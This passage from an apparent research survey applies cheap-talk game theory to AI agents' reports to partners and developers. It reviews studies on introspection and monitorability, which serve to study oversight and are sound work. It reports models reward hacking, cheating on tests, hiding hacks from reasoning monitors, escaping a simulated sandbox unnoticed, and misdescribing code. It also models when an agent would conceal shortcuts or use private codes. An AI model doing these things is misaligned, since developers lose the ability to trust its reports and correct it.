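where I is again mutual information. This is the data-processing inequality of information theory. Honesty and a shared code can make the two sides equal, but they can't make the message more informative than the signal.

Suppose A takes a shortcut in 20% of jobs. It notices 60% of the shortcuts it takes, wrongly flags 10% of the clean jobs, and honestly reports whatever it notices. In 100 jobs, the average outcome is:

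| | A reports a shortcut | A reports none |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut taken | 12 | 8 |
| No shortcut | 8 | 72 |

Only 12 of the 20 reports (60%) are true, and 8 of the 80 jobs without a report (10%) contain a shortcut. The messages remove 25% of the variance and carry 21% of the information about whether A took a shortcut, and making A more honest wouldn't raise either figure. A report's reliability also depends on how common shortcuts are. If A took them in only 2% of jobs and noticed them just as well, only 11% of its reports would be true.

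The team also does worse. In the example where building on a shortcut lowers the shared payoff by 0.1 and a repair lowers it by 0.02, B should repair when A reports a shortcut and build directly otherwise. The expected loss is then 0.012, compared with 0.02 without messages and 0.004 if A always knew when it had taken a shortcut. A's imperfect self-knowledge halves the team's possible gain from communication.

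If A's signal comes in degrees, A also needs a rule for how sure to be before it reports. A repair benefits the team on average when the chance of a shortcut is above 0.02/0.1, or 20%, so A serves the shared payoff by reporting only above that level. A developer who loses 1 from a missed shortcut would want a report at 2%. A could therefore be completely honest with B and still not report many cases that the developer would want to inspect.

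The same limit applies to the work remaining. If A's estimates have a root-mean-square error of 0.115, B loses at least 0.0132 on average even if A reports them exactly. B loses as much in the four-interval equilibrium at b = 0.04, where A knows the state but has a reason to exaggerate.

### Small networks that learn to signal their own state

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, studied whether agents that start without any language learn to send messages about themselves. Two small neural networks play episodes of ten steps. Each has a private state of 0, 1 or 2 and a second private number, its context. At every step, each agent sends one of seven tokens, one of which stands for silence, and takes two actions. The correct action about its own state is

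(own state + own context + step) mod 3

where "mod 3" means the remainder after division by 3. The correct action about its partner follows the same formula with the partner's state in place of its own. At step 3, an agent with context 4 whose partner is in state 2 should choose 0, because 9 divides evenly by 3. It can't know this unless the partner has revealed its state. Wu and Xiao describe the task as cooperative, but their formula scores each agent on its own two actions, so this isn't clearly a case of one shared payoff.

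Wu and Xiao trained ten pairs of agents from scratch and found that messages were almost entirely about the sender's own state. They expected this, since the partner needs that information and can't see it. In contexts the agents hadn't met in training, a message carried about 36 times as much information about the sender's state as about the partner's. Replacing incoming messages with silence lowered the score by 0.288. No two pairs settled on the same code, and each agent learned to read its partner's code but not its own. As a result, messages were worth only about 0.04 to an agent paired with a copy of itself.

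The agents also kept a lasting record of their own state. In one test, the researchers showed each agent its state only at the start of the episode. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a fact from a network's internal numbers. The probe identified the agent's own state every time at all ten steps. For the partner's state, it did no better than chance at the start but was right 99.9% of the time two steps later, after messages had arrived. The lasting record of an agent's own state was also expected, because the networks have a memory and need that state at every step.

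Wu and Xiao showed each agent a copy of its own previous message, but replaced the copy with a random token a quarter of the time. They also penalised agents slightly for speaking. An agent was 11.8 percentage points more likely to speak after seeing a corrupted copy than after seeing a clean one, while its partner's behaviour barely changed.

The researchers removed or altered parts of the system to find out what the sender was reacting to. Silencing the partner's messages left the effect at 11.7 points, but silencing the echo removed it. They also forced the sender to transmit a token it hadn't chosen, then echoed that token back unchanged. The sender reacted just as strongly as when noise had altered only the echo, so it was comparing the echo with the message it had meant to send rather than the one it transmitted.

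This ability depended on the echo because an agent computes its internal state for each step before the noise acts, so that state can't reveal the error. The evidence arrives one step later, with the echo. When Wu and Xiao trained new pairs without an echo, messages were still worth 0.283, but the agents showed no reaction to corrupted echoes. A good team score therefore doesn't imply that agents can notice their own errors. In the coding job, A's nearest equivalent to an echo would be feedback on what its commands actually did, such as a list of the lines it changed.

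Agents that noticed an error often didn't correct it usefully. They actively sent further messages in only three of the ten runs. In five, they sent one after fewer than 10% of the errors, too rarely to help, and in two they hardly sent any. When agents did send one after a forced token, they repeated the wrong token 39% of the time. They sent the token they had intended only 5% of the time, so a developer reading those messages would not have learned what the sender meant to say.

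### Do language models know how they behave?

Unlike these small networks, language models have learned from vast amounts of human writing about inner states, so they can describe themselves fluently whether or not the description is true. Researchers therefore look for privileged access, a way of knowing one's own states that outsiders lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can notice without observing their own behaviour. A self-report based on public evidence is less useful to a developer, who could examine the same evidence directly.

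An agent can sometimes report its own state correctly by using evidence available to anyone. Comsa and Shanahan reported in 2025 that a language model could identify its own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are, after writing a sentence. But according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Song and colleagues found that models predict their own temperature no better than they predict other models'. The text contains clues to the temperature that any reader can use.

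Binder and colleagues obtained a more positive result. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and a second model to predict the first model's behaviour from records of it. The first model's predictions were more accurate. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with a study in which models' judgments about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models, and calls the overall evidence mixed.

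Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models can predict the situations in which they are likely to misbehave. They used 12 model configurations and nine evaluations, including one for reward hacking, in which a model games its tests instead of doing the task properly. For each model, they correlated the rates of misbehavior it predicted for itself in different situations with its measured rates. A correlation of 1 would be perfect, and 0 would mean the predictions were useless for telling the situations apart.

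When the models saw only a description of each situation, their predictions of their own behaviour had an average correlation of 0.04 with what they did. Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. It was slightly higher, at 0.28, when the researchers asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead. Other models' self-reports predicted a model's behaviour better still, at 0.35. The frontier models in the study, such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were no better at identifying which tendencies were their own.

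There was little self-knowledge to find about reward hacking, because most models game tests in the same situations. A model's behaviour had a correlation of 0.89 with the average behaviour of the other models. Models differed far more on two evaluations of whether agents break their operating rules. On these, a model's answers about itself predicted its behaviour better than its answers about agents in general (0.11 and 0.22, compared with −0.09 and 0.02), but other models' answers about themselves predicted it about as well or better.

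Models also gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves, estimating their own rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower than those of a generic agent. A developer who wants a realistic estimate may therefore do better to ask what agents in general would do.

### Planting a state and asking about it

Researchers can't check a report about an internal state unless they know what the state is. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, therefore put a known state into a model. To represent a concept such as "dust", he recorded the model's activations after a request to talk about that word and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the difference to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. An answer counted as correct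 only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the word, since it might otherwise have inferred the injection from its own text.

Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best settings. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Injecting concepts didn't make it answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the result.

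These figures mean a report is much more informative than silence. If a state were present in 20% of cases, as in the coding example, it would still be present in about 17% of the cases with no report. Reports would be reliable only if false alarms were very rare. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and at that rate more than a third of the reports would be false.

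In one failed trial, Lindsey planted the concept "ocean", and the model denied noticing anything but added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When the model succeeded, it often embellished, such as by saying that constellations had appeared vividly in its processing. Lindsey could confirm only that the model had noticed something and named the right concept.

Another of Lindsey's tests resembles Wu and Xiao's echo. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. If he had also planted the concept of bread in its earlier activations, it answered that the word was intentional. The model was apparently checking a record of its earlier intentions, and Lindsey could mislead it by altering that record.

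### When the information is there but the report is wrong

A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model lacked the information. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered a model's activations at one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. Early in the model's training, a probe identified the altered sentence 98% of the time, while the model's answers were no better than guessing, at 11%. By the end of training, the probe was right 99% of the time and the model 90%. But when the researchers altered a slightly later layer, the fully trained model was right only 38% of the time.

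Some models seem to have learned to deny internal states. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found clear signs inside a Qwen model that it had detected planted concepts, though it normally denied this in its answers. Adding a document that argued for the possibility of AI introspection raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false alarms. The information in its answers about which of nine concepts the researchers had planted rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, out of a possible 3.17.

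*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces part of the problem to post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before post-training, Google's Gemma 3 27B reported detecting a planted concept about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Afterwards it gave no false alarms, but at one strength of injection it detected only 10.8% of planted concepts. Disabling its tendency to refuse requests raised the detection rate to 63.8% and the false alarm rate to 7.3%, close to the rates in the coding example. Adding a small, trained constant adjustment to the activations raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without increasing false alarms.

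A model can also use different parts to detect a change and to say where it happened. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) planted a concept at one of ten positions or nowhere. On average, three models named the right position in 44–66% of trials with a planted concept and correctly answered "none" in 63–89% of trials without one. The researchers had selected concepts that the models located well, so these rates are probably higher than for concepts in general. Accuracy also depended on wording. When the ten positions were labeled with digits, shuffling the digits cut one model's correct "none" answers from 70% to 13%. Changing a small group of components could make a model answer "none" even when other components still supplied the location.

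### What the models are detecting

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model may notice only that something is odd. They added trials in which they injected nothing into the model's activations but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Two models that had passed a version of Lindsey's test often reported an injection in these trials too. When given a choice between an altered prompt, altered activations and no change, the models still couldn't tell the two alterations apart.

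Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' activations. Classifiers that saw only the input did at least as well as the models, so the models may have been relying on the text. When the researchers made the labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level they would reach by always guessing the most common label.

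Other results suggest that a planted change may be easy to detect without much self-knowledge. Rubin and colleagues' probe found the altered sentence 37% of the time in a network with random weights, well above chance. The network was untrained, so the trace the probe detected comes from its architecture. Lederman and Mahowald found that models often detect a disturbance but make up its content.

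A developer may not care whether a report meets a philosopher's definition of introspection, because an agent that reliably said "something is wrong with my last answer" would be useful even if it were only detecting oddity. But an agent that routinely takes shortcuts may not detect them as odd. These tests also plant artificial states, often at several times the strength of normal activity, so their hit rates are weak evidence of how often an agent would notice a fault that arose in ordinary work.

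### Reports of experience

There is no agreed way to check self-reports of pain, desires or consciousness. In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, Perez and Long (2023) considered such statements from the language models of the time worthless as evidence. A model may write "I am in pain" because people write it, or deny being in pain because human raters preferred the denial.

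One proposal is to train models on many questions about themselves that have known answers, such as how likely they are to solve a given problem. Developers would then test the models on new categories of checkable questions. If the models did well, developers would ask them about experience, hoping that whatever ability the models had learned would carry over.

Under the proposal, developers would train models to answer truthfully in general and filter out training text that encourages them to imitate human claims. They would also control for what a model could infer from outside evidence, such as philosophy papers about AI, and avoid giving it strategic reasons to misreport. They would then check whether its answers stayed consistent across contexts and similar models, whether it stood by them when challenged, and whether plausible internal states had caused them.

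The last step is the weak point, because developers can test a model only on categories they can check. Success on those can't directly confirm that the ability extends to experience. The same problem arose with codes, where examples about the work remaining couldn't settle what A means by "I have doubts". Perez and Long acknowledge that the training might also change the states it is meant to reveal. The method also can't persuade someone who believes that only living organisms can be conscious.

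*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) argues that developers also create a circular problem when they train a model to deny experience, because its denial is then no longer evidence. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) supports this worry. It concludes from questionnaires given to 206 models that post-training encourages models to claim some inner states, such as warmth, and suppresses their claims to other states, which they still readily attribute to someone else. A result from Gemma is also consistent with the worry, since disabling refusals made it better at reporting states that researchers had verifiably planted. But the untrained version gave many false alarms, so removing such training doesn't automatically make a model's claims true.

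Later experiments give some support to the idea of training on checkable reports. Plunkett and colleagues taught models to weigh the features of a choice in randomly generated ways and found that the models could report the weights accurately. Training them to report the weights improved their reports, and the improvement carried over to other cases, according to *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025). In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), after training, a model with an implanted habit of lying gave a correct general description of the habit in 420 of 500 answers.

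Blandfort and Pawar had less success. Training a model on records of its own behaviour improved its predictions about that behaviour, but the gains didn't extend broadly to other behaviours. The training also changed how the model behaved, so its predictions partly described how it had behaved before training. None of these experiments tests whether a model's reports of experience are accurate.

A shared reward improves only the self-reports that the partner can use. It trains agent A to estimate the remaining work more accurately, because its partner B relies on that estimate, but the reward doesn't depend on whether A is telling the truth when it says it is frustrated.

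Wu and Xiao's approach avoids one of the problems that Perez and Long describe, because their agents have never read human text and so can't copy what people say about experience. Wu and Xiao don't treat these agents' signals as evidence of experience, but they would like to know whether agents in richer environments might invent a word for consciousness.

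## What changes when the agents care how the developer reacts

Developers usually read a log to act on it. If A's payoff depends on what the developer does, A has to consider both B and the developer each time it writes to B.

### Two gaps between the agents and the developer

The agents' aims can differ from the developer's because of two gaps. The reward gap is the difference between what the shared reward measures and what the developer wants. In the coding example, the automatic tests miss the disabled security check, so A and B can earn the maximum reward and still hand over unsafe code. The learning gap is the difference between the reward and what the agents learn to pursue. If the attempts that finished early also scored best in every training job, the agents might learn to aim for an early finish, and keep aiming for it in a job where rushing makes the tests fail. Better tests would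 narrow the reward gap but might not change the learning gap.

Neither gap gives A a reason to mislead B. V now stands for whatever the two agents have learned to pursue. The earlier proof that the best pair of strategies is an equilibrium needs only that both agents have the same V, so it holds even if V is very different from what the developer wants. For example, if both agents care about finishing early, A will tell B the truth about anything that affects how early they can finish.

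The proof requires that A and B learned the same thing. A always works first and B always works last, so the same reward could train them to care about different things, such as a tidy handover for A and a quick finish for B. That would create a bias b between them, and their messages would become coarse whether or not a developer was reading.

A passive reader is a developer whose reaction doesn't enter A's objective. A developer who repairs the code by hand after the job is still passive if nothing A pursues depends on the repair, but one whose reading of the log later affects a training score isn't passive, even if they never answer the agents. The objective here is the one A has learned, which may differ from the reward formula. If readers' approval and high rewards went together in A's earlier training, A might keep seeking approval in a job where the reward ignores the log. Leaving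 the log out of the reward therefore makes A more likely to treat the developer as passive, but doesn't guarantee it.

A has a reason to slant a message to influence the developer only if A cares how the developer reacts and wants a different reaction from the one a fully informed developer would choose. If A cares about the reaction but both want the same one in every state, A does best by telling the truth.

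Text can still mislead a passive reader. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three open-weight models on deliberately faulty rewards. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but only answers that exceeded it earned the reward. In another, code earned the reward if it passed some of the tests but not all. The reward never depended on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. By the end of training, the models exploited the faulty reward in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for models trained on the correct one. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of these cases. Some answers were three times the word limit, even though the reasoning before them was mostly about staying within it.

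Nobody had rewarded the models for hiding anything. Yan and Hewitt's explanation is that a model reasons mainly about what its prompt mentions, while training changes what it does. When they had another language model guess what the reward favoured and added that guess to the prompt during training, their two measures of monitorability rose by 24 and 42 percentage points. No partner relied on this reasoning, so it was not under the pressure to be accurate that B's needs put on A's messages. Still, the result suggests that a misleading log is not always evidence of a motive to mislead.

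### One message, two readers

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) analyzes a sender who cares how two readers respond. The model is the smallest possible case, with two states and two actions for each reader. Each reader cares only about the state and its own action.

In the coding example, the job is clean in state 1 and has a shortcut in state 2. B can build directly on A's code or repair it first, and the developer can accept the work or order a review. In state 1, B would choose to build directly and the developer would choose to accept. In state 2, B would choose to repair the code and the developer would choose to order a review. A gains v₁ in state 1 and v₂ in state 2 when B responds correctly instead of wrongly, and w₁ and w₂ when the developer does. A negative number means that A would prefer the wrong response.

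If A tells the truth in state 1 and both readers believe it, A gets v₁ + w₁. If it lies and they believe it, A gets 0. The same goes for state 2, so honest public reports are an equilibrium exactly when

v₁ + w₁ ≥ 0 and v₂ + w₂ ≥ 0

The condition for a private message to B is that v₁ and v₂ are both at least zero, and the condition for a private message to the developer is that w₁ and w₂ are both at least zero.

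Suppose v = (3, 3) and w = (2, −2). A gains 3 when B responds correctly in either state, gains 2 when the developer accepts clean work, and loses 2 when the developer reviews a shortcut. If A wrote to the developer alone, it would call every job clean, and the developer would ignore the message. When B reads the same message, A can't deceive the developer without also deceiving B. Admitting a shortcut then earns A 3 − 2 = 1, while hiding it earns 0, so A admits it.

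Now suppose a review lowers A's payoff more, so that w = (2, −5). An admission earns A 3 − 5 = −2, and A would do better to call the job clean. B and the developer can both work this out, so neither believes A when it calls the job clean. A would have told B the truth in private, but B loses that information because the developer also reads the report.

Farrell and Gibbons distinguish five cases. The table gives an example of each.

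| Case | v (partner) | w (developer) | v + w | Honest to B alone? | Honest to the developer alone? | Honest in public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | (3, 3) | (2, 1) | (5, 4) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One-sided discipline | (3, 3) | (2, −2) | (5, 1) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Subversion | (3, 3) | (2, −5) | (5, −2) | Yes | No | No |
| Mutual discipline | (3, −1) | (−1, 3) | (2, 2) | No | No | Yes |
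| No communication | (3, −1) | (2, −5) | (5, −6) | No | No | No |

Under full communication, A does not want to deceive either reader. Under one-sided discipline, A wants to inform one reader, and this keeps it honest with the other. Under subversion, A's wish to deceive one reader makes its reports unreliable to both.

Mutual discipline is the surprising case, because A can be believed in public even though neither reader could believe it in private. In the table's example, A wants B to build directly on its work even when A took a shortcut, and wants the developer to review the work even when it is clean, perhaps because a review brings extra computing time. In public, any lie that helped A with one reader would hurt it more with the other. Farrell and Gibbons mention a firm that wants the agencies rating its bonds to think well of its finances and its union to think badly of them. A second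 reader doesn't help if A wants to hide shortcuts from both, as in the table's last row.

If A can be honest with each reader separately, A can also be honest with both at once, because two non-negative numbers can't have a negative sum.

When A and B share a payoff, A never gains from a wrong response by B, so neither entry of v can be negative. That leaves only full communication, one-sided discipline and subversion. In the earlier repair example, building on a shortcut lowered the shared payoff by 0.1 and a repair lowered it by 0.02, so v = (0.02, 0.08). A will admit a shortcut in the log as long as a review lowers A's own payoff by no more than 0.08. If the review lowers it by 0.05, the developer hears about every shortcut A notices. At 0.1, A stops reporting them and B goes back to building on faulty code. A developer who raises this penalty to discourage shortcuts may well get fewer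 of them, but above 0.08 will no longer get reports of the rest.

B's presence keeps A honest only about the facts that B acts on. Farrell and Gibbons note that a reader whose best action never changes can be left out of the analysis. If a repair isn't worthwhile for the team, the developer is therefore the only audience that matters, and even the slightest burden from review will make A conceal the shortcut.

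A may also prefer to reveal nothing even when an honest equilibrium exists. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a boss who knows which of two employees will get a promotion. If each would stay for a fair chance at it, the boss can keep both by revealing nothing. Something similar can happen with w = (2, −2). Suppose that, if told nothing, B would repair the work to be safe and the developer would accept it. An agent that took a shortcut then gets 3 from staying silent, because B responds correctly and the developer doesn't, but only 1 from admitting the shortcut. If both readers would instead assume that the job was clean, the agent gets 0 from staying silent and prefers to admit the shortcut.

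These results leave out strategies that involve chance. Goltsman and Pavlov (2008) point out in *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences* that a sender who randomises can sometimes convey information in public where Farrell and Gibbons find that none gets through. This can happen in the subversion example if the developer is suspicious. Suppose that A takes a shortcut in 20% of jobs and that the developer orders a review unless at least 90% sure that a job is clean. A calls every clean job clean, admits 56% of its shortcuts and calls the rest clean. A job that A calls clean is then 90% likely to be clean, so the developer is indifferent and can review 40% of such jobs. An agent with a shortcut expects −2 whether it admits it (3 − 5) or hides it (0.4 × −5), so it has no reason to change its strategy. If the developer accepted work by default, the same agent would admit nothing.

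### How much a public message reveals

With only two states, A reveals either everything or nothing unless it randomises. When the state is instead the amount of work remaining, θ, A can give a partial answer. Suppose the developer reads A's message and grants computing time to match the work that seems to be left. A is content for B to know θ exactly but wants the developer to think that θ + β remains, so that A gets more time.

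If both readers understand the message, they draw the same estimate from it, *e*. B commits that much effort and the developer grants that much time. With a weight of λ on the developer's reaction and 1 − λ on B's, A's payoff is

−(1 − λ)(e − θ)² − λ(e − θ − β)²

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

−(e − θ − λβ)² − λ(1 − λ)β²

The last term doesn't depend on the message, so A can't influence it. The rest is the payoff of a sender in Crawford and Sobel's model with a bias of λβ, so that model's interval formulas apply directly. The table shows the most informative equilibrium at each weight when β = 0.4.

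| Reader weight λ | Effective bias λβ | Most intervals | Boundaries | Share of variance removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No limit | Exact reports possible | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.84 |
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| 0.7 | 0.28 | 1 (babbling) | None | 0 |

At λ = 0.5, A can credibly say only whether more or less than a tenth of the job remains. At λ = 0.7, neither reader would believe anything it says.

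A bias of 0.4 is well above the limit of 1/4, so if A wrote to the developer alone, the developer would learn nothing at any positive λ. In the middle rows, the developer learns something only because B reads the same message. This is one-sided discipline again, and it lasts until λβ reaches 1/4, here at λ = 0.625. Above that weight the developer's presence subverts the messages completely, but it hurts B at much lower weights. At λ = 0.5, B's average loss is 0.061, compared with zero when the developer is a passive reader and 0.083 when there are no messages.

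When λβ is small, the message removes a share of roughly 1 − 4λβ. The share depends only on this product, so halving the developer's influence on A's payoff helps as much as halving the disagreement. A developer who can't change what A wants might still be able to keep decisions about computing time from affecting A's score.

This result is a special case of one by Goltsman and Pavlov. They extend Crawford and Sobel's model to two readers and show that a sender who cares about both equally speaks in public as if to a single reader with the average of the two biases. With squared losses, they also allow unequal weights and more readers, using a weighted average. In the coding example, A's bias towards B is zero, so the effective bias is λβ. If the bonus for early delivery were restored and gave A a bias of b towards B, the effective bias would be (1 − λ)b + λβ.

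Two biases in opposite directions can therefore cancel out. Suppose A cares equally about both readers and wants B's effort to be 0.3 too high and the developer's estimate to be 0.3 too low. Neither reader could learn anything from A in private, but exact public reports are an equilibrium because the average bias is zero. Goltsman and Pavlov show that this holds for equal and opposite biases of any size.

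### Public and private messages

We can see how much of this depends on the common log by comparing it with a model in which A writes to each reader privately. The comparison is theoretical and doesn't assume that real agents have a channel their developer can't see. Goltsman and Pavlov prove that with private messages, each reader learns exactly what it would learn if it were the only reader. With β = 0.4, B then learns θ exactly and the developer learns nothing.

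Both agents prefer this to the public message when λ = 0.5. A's average loss falls from 0.141 to 0.122 and B's falls to zero, while the developer loses the 27% reduction in variance that the public message provided. The agents would disagree if β were between 0.25 and about 0.289. By Goltsman and Pavlov's payoffs, A would then rather speak in public, because it would gain more from having a developer who is at least partly informed than it would lose from being less precise with B.

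Goltsman and Pavlov also let the sender combine public and private messages. One of their examples, reversed to fit the coding job, sets λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25. In it, A first says publicly whether more or less than about 27% of the work remains. If less remains, A then tells B the exact amount privately; otherwise, it tells B nothing more.

A withholds something it has no reason to hide from B because this keeps its reports to the developer credible. If B always got the exact figure in private, A could exaggerate to the developer without misinforming B, and the developer would stop listening. Under this arrangement, an agent that exaggerates also leaves B badly informed. The arrangement removes 59% of the variance for the developer, compared with 56% for a public message alone and zero for separate private ones. Goltsman and Pavlov don't address whether agents would find such a delicate arrangement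 by trial and error.

The λβ formula assumes that the developer understands the log as well as B does. If A and B shared a code that the developer couldn't read, they would in effect have a private channel, even though the developer could see every message. B would then no longer keep A honest with the developer. Drift away from ordinary language makes the log harder to read whatever the value of λ, but it is more worrying when λ is above zero because it can also remove A's reason to be truthful in the part the developer can still read.

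### Do current models take their readers into account?

The theory doesn't provide a value for λ. Most of the relevant experiments test whether a single model, with no partner, changes its text or behaviour when someone else is reading.

The most direct evidence comes from training in which a reward depends on the reasoning text. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which the reward put pressure on the model's reasoning. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. Signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common, while words related to hacking became 61% less common. In a comparable run after the reasoning had been removed from view, the model kept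 mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

That comparison comes close to switching λ on and off, and the result is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is only one small run. The direction of the effect is fairly well supported, since Yan and Hewitt cite five earlier papers from 2025 and 2026 in which training against a monitor made reasoning less revealing. Their own result shows that a reward that ignores the reasoning doesn't make it revealing either.

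Applying training pressure shows a developer what agents can learn to do, but it is less clear whether released models already adjust to their readers. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) addressed part of this question in December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and the accompanying technical paper by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. Both publications conclude from pre-release tests of models that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

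A Chinese news summary, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives many of the figures. In 96% of runs in one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found in its own tests that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after it told them about a monitor.

The first two observations show that models think about who might be reading, but not that they care how the reader reacts, which is what λ measures. OpenAI's finding is stronger evidence that they care because the text itself changed, though a shorter text isn't necessarily less honest.

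AISI also measured abilities that would make slanted or incomplete reports easier to produce. Recent models were better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out its working, up from about six minutes for earlier models. An agent that can do more without written reasoning has less need to put its plans where a developer can read them.

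In another test, AISI had models try to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can reach. The monitor had access to their actions but not their reasoning. AISI tested Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. In the least protected version of the sandbox, the model refused in 64% of runs. When it did attempt an escape, it succeeded without raising an alarm 45% of the time, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The monitor detected nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps, and AISI still considers monitoring useful.

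Telling a model about a reader is a simple way to test whether it reacts to one. Ghosh (2026) did this in *Truthgate*, using coding tasks much like the running example. Each task included a test that required a wrong answer, so an agent could pass only by cheating, for instance by adding a special case for that input. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 22 of 60 tasks. It cheated on 8 when an added sentence said that an AI reviewer would read the full transcript, on 6 when the sentence said there would be a human reviewer, and on 6 when it said only that the session was recorded. Its success on tasks it could solve honestly didn't change.

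The notices may have worked largely by reminding Sonnet what the developer wanted, rather than because Sonnet cared about being caught. A plain instruction not to write special cases for the tests, which mentioned no reader, cut the number of cheats to 1. In a further experiment, Ghosh offered Sonnet a command shell described as unrecorded. None of its four remaining cheats used the shell, though four cases are too few to settle much.

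What the agents said about their cheating also suggests that they weren't trying to conceal it. In 52 cheats, Sonnet and the larger Opus 5.5 never mentioned their special cases unprompted, but mostly they wrote no visible text. When Ghosh asked for a final report, the agents disclosed all 55 cheats, including three by the smaller Haiku 5.5. They seem to have been silent because nobody had asked, rather than to deceive. But they had already passed by then, and faced no penalty for their answers. In Farrell and Gibbons's terms, w₂ may have been close to zero, so the experiment can't show what the same agents would say if admissions were penalized.

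The notices also changed how Sonnet did the work, an effect that cheap-talk theory leaves out. Crawford and Sobel take the state as given and ask how the sender describes it, but Sonnet mostly responded to a reader by taking fewer shortcuts, which changed the state itself. This helps a developer who always reads the log, but it also means that watched jobs are a poor guide to how often agents take shortcuts in unwatched ones.

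Other studies of the effect of observation have had mixed results. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) tested how often 11 models acknowledged that a hint had influenced them. Telling the models that somebody was observing their reasoning raised the rate by 1.1 percentage points, which could easily be chance. In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) ran 100 debates among four agents built on GPT-5.2. Telling the agents that researchers were monitoring them made their vocabulary more varied during a debate, and telling them that they had an audience which wasn't evaluating them made their messages longer. This is one of the few results about messages between agents, but it concerns style and doesn't show whether the agents became more or less truthful.

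Newer models may respond more strongly to being told that they are being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line to one task saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The post describes these results as very tentative. In some runs, Fable 5.2 also did something closer to distorting a message. It said that its solution used slightly different numbers from those in its code, which hid what the code did. At first this made the automatic graders look mistaken, although they had correctly marked the runs as cheating.

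Anthropic has published a related measurement for Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during automated audits and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the choices changed. The 43% could include transcripts in which the model behaved better because it suspected a test and transcripts in which it merely described its behaviour more favourably. Only the second kind would make its reports less reliable.

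## How trained honesty changes what language models say

Crawford and Sobel assume that lying does not in itself reduce the sender's payoff. This assumption may not hold for agents built on language models, because developers train these models to be truthful before putting them in a team. A KL penalty in later training can help preserve that truthfulness. Such an agent may therefore avoid a false statement even when it would gain from the reader's response to it.

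### When lying has a cost

Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, adds such a cost to Crawford and Sobel's model. Messages now have literal meanings. If A claims that x of the work remains when the true amount is θ, its payoff is

−(a − θ − b)² − k(x − θ)²

where k is the weight on lying. At k = 0, talk is cheap again.

A still exaggerates in almost every state, however large k is. Suppose b = 0.04, k = 1 and half the work remains. In equilibrium, A claims 0.54, and B expects the exaggeration and commits 0.5. A loses 0.0016 because B commits less effort than A wants, and another 0.0016 for the lie. If A claimed 0.5, B would take that to mean 0.46, and A would lose 0.0064. A therefore has to exaggerate to be understood correctly, even though it would lose less if B expected the plain truth.

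An agent with 0.99 of the work remaining can't claim that 1.03 remains, so near the top of the range the agent always claims that all of it remains. Below some cutoff, the agent makes a different inflated claim for each amount, so B can work out the truth. The table shows the results of Kartik's equations for b = 0.04.

| Weight on lying k | States revealed exactly | States that share a message | Claim when half remains | Share of variance removed |
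|---|---|---|---|---|
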